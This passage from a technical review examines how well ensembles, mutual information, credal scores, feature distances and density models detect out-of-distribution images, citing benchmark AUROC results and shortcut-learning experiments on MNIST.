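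Which of these happens depends on the functions that the prior allows. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) shows this with two extreme cases. In the first, a model has only two candidate functions, which differ everywhere. A little data from one region is enough to identify the right one, and all uncertainty disappears, even far from that region. The second is a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel, which makes the function's values at distant points nearly independent. With a length scale of 1 and a single noiseless observation, the variance at distance $d$ from the observed point is $1 - e^{-d^2}$ times the prior variance. This is 0 at the observed point, 63% of the prior variance at a distance of 1 and 98% at a distance of 2.

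D'Angelo and Henning studied infinitely wide neural networks, for which they could compute the posterior exactly. With common architectures, the uncertainty did not follow the distribution of the training data, and results for networks of ordinary width were consistent with this. They also expect a trade-off between generalisation and detection, because prior knowledge that helps a network generalise can reduce its uncertainty on out-of-distribution inputs.

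Weights that the training data leave unconstrained can make ensemble members disagree, but they are a better reason to expect disagreement on noise than on a new class. Noise creates differences between neighbouring pixels that hardly occur in training. The edges, colours and textures of a new class, such as glaciers, probably do occur in the training images, only in other combinations, so the data have constrained many of the weights that respond to them. Most ensembles lack this source of disagreement anyway.

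Finite experiments don't consistently show the decline that Li and colleagues predict. For example, when Raina and Schmah increased their training set from 500 to 5,000 digits, MI detected all three kinds of unfamiliar image better.

### What ensembles achieve on new classes

*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, November 2026) benchmarked over 20 methods using ResNet-50 networks and ImageNet. The near-OOD sets were SSB-hard, which contains the new classes easiest to confuse with familiar ones, and NINCO, whose makers checked every image for familiar objects. The far-OOD sets were Textures and iNaturalist. The table shows AUROCs averaged over three runs.

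| Method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 77.7% | 77.9% |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 78.8% | 80.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 77.3% | 78.0% |
| Ten heads on one backbone, MI | 68.1% | 73.3% |
| Deep ensemble of ten, MI | 78.3% | 82.0% |
| Same ensemble, credal score | 80.0% | 82.8% |
| Feature density (DDU) | 68.1% | 79.8% |

The ensemble beat a single network by four points on far-OOD images but by less than one on near-OOD images. A single network with temperature scaling did slightly better than the ensemble on near-OOD images and achieved more than half of the ensemble's gain on far-OOD images.

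The ensemble may have been at a disadvantage, since all ten networks started from the same pretrained weights and differed only because of randomness in further training. On CIFAR-10, where the networks started from different random weights, the ensemble raised the near-OOD AUROC from 87.2% to 90.1% and the far-OOD AUROC from 91.2% to 92.8%.

The near-OOD average also combines two very different results. The ensemble's MI had an AUROC of 71.7% on SSB-hard and 84.9% on NINCO, and the NINCO result was higher than the result on either far set. A new class that closely resembles a known one is much harder to detect, and the label "near" doesn't reliably identify such classes.

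The credal score uses the same ten networks. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any network gives, and considers every distribution within those limits. The score is the largest entropy among these distributions minus the smallest. Suppose nine networks give forest a probability of 0.99 and one gives it 0.01. MI is then 0.286, but it would be 0.637 if the networks were split evenly between those two values. The credal score is 0.637 in both cases, because a single network is enough to set a limit. On near-OOD images, changing the formula this way helped more than replacing one network with ten.

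Hofman and colleagues also found that the members usually agree on the most likely class, for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. So the ensemble's MI seems to detect new classes mostly because the members differ in confidence, and less often because they predict different classes. This fits the idea that networks can share a wrong answer, but it also shows that MI can still give some warning when they do. The benchmark doesn't show whether PE would have done better, because it used only epistemic scores for OOD detection.

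These results support the reply that a score can be useful without defining what it detects. An AUROC of 82% is well above chance, and a high MI can be a good reason to send an image to a person. A low MI is much weaker evidence that the image is familiar. This problem remains if the detector is judged by the errors it catches, as Guérin and colleagues recommend. Every prediction on a new class is wrong, so a glacier image that the detector accepts still counts as a missed error.

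### Confident for the wrong reason

A high MI can also be misleading. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, studied shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. They grouped the MNIST digits into three classes, 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9, and left out the zeros to use as a new kind of input. In some training sets, they coloured each image red, green or blue according to its class. They trained ensembles of three small networks and tested them on black-and-white zeros.

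Without the colours, MI varied widely across the zeros and was close to its maximum for only a few. When 95% or all of the training images were coloured, most zeros produced nearly the highest possible MI, with almost no expected entropy. The networks were each confident but tended to choose different classes. A detector based on MI would look excellent in this test.

But the networks had mostly learned colours rather than shapes. The ensemble, trained only on coloured images, correctly classified 41% of familiar digits in black and white, compared with 97% for an ensemble trained without colours. Some of these familiar digits also had a high MI, so the score probably reflected the missing colour as much as the new digit. All three networks might well have confidently given a red zero the same label, which would have put its MI near 0.

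The form of the shortcut also matters. When Wimmer and colleagues coloured a single corner pixel in every training image instead of the whole image, the members first disagreed about the zeros, then began to agree again later in training. The zeros were equally new in every experiment, so the changes in MI came from the training data and the stage of training. These results come from small networks and simple digits, but shortcuts also occur in real data. For example, a land-cover network might identify forest by a colour cast found only in one season's images.

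### Distances and densities

Some detectors avoid label probabilities and measure how far an input lies from the training data. The best-known one uses the features $e(x)$ from the network's last hidden layer and computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

$$\text{score}(x) = \min_c\, (e(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e(x) - \mu_c)$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$ and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features around those averages. A difference counts for more along directions in which training images hardly vary. This can flag an input even if the network is confident about its label.

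Feature distance fails if the network maps the new class onto a familiar one. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks. The network gave dogs almost the same features as cats, and the distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Larger networks keep more of the relevant information, but the distance doesn't show which features matter. Using only the most informative directions in feature space raised its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD by over ten points on average. However, finding those directions requires examples of the OOD data, and the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

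In the *probly* benchmark, the DDU method measures the density of a single network's features instead of a distance. On ImageNet, it scored two points higher than the ordinary network on far-OOD images but almost ten points lower on near-OOD ones. On CIFAR-10, it outperformed the ordinary network on both, scoring 89.9% and 93.5%.

Density models of the images themselves estimate $p(x \mid \text{ID})$, one of the terms in the odds, but even knowing this term exactly does not guarantee the best detector. Li and colleagues give an example in which ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect density model flags values far from 0 in either direction, although a value of −3 is much more likely to be ID. Its AUROC is 0.855, compared with 0.921 for a detector that flags high values. But choosing the better detector requires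 knowing which side of 0 the OOD inputs lie on.

More capable density models don't solve this problem. In Li and colleagues' tests, a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures. It could often reconstruct textures it had never trained on from noisy copies, so its reconstruction error was a poor sign that they were new.

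Another option is to train on examples of unfamiliar inputs, with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Outlier exposure instead trains the network to be uncertain about such examples. This method improved detection on most of their tests with new classes, but lowered accuracy on familiar classes by more than 10% under covariate shift, including on the corrupted pictures of CIFAR-10-C.
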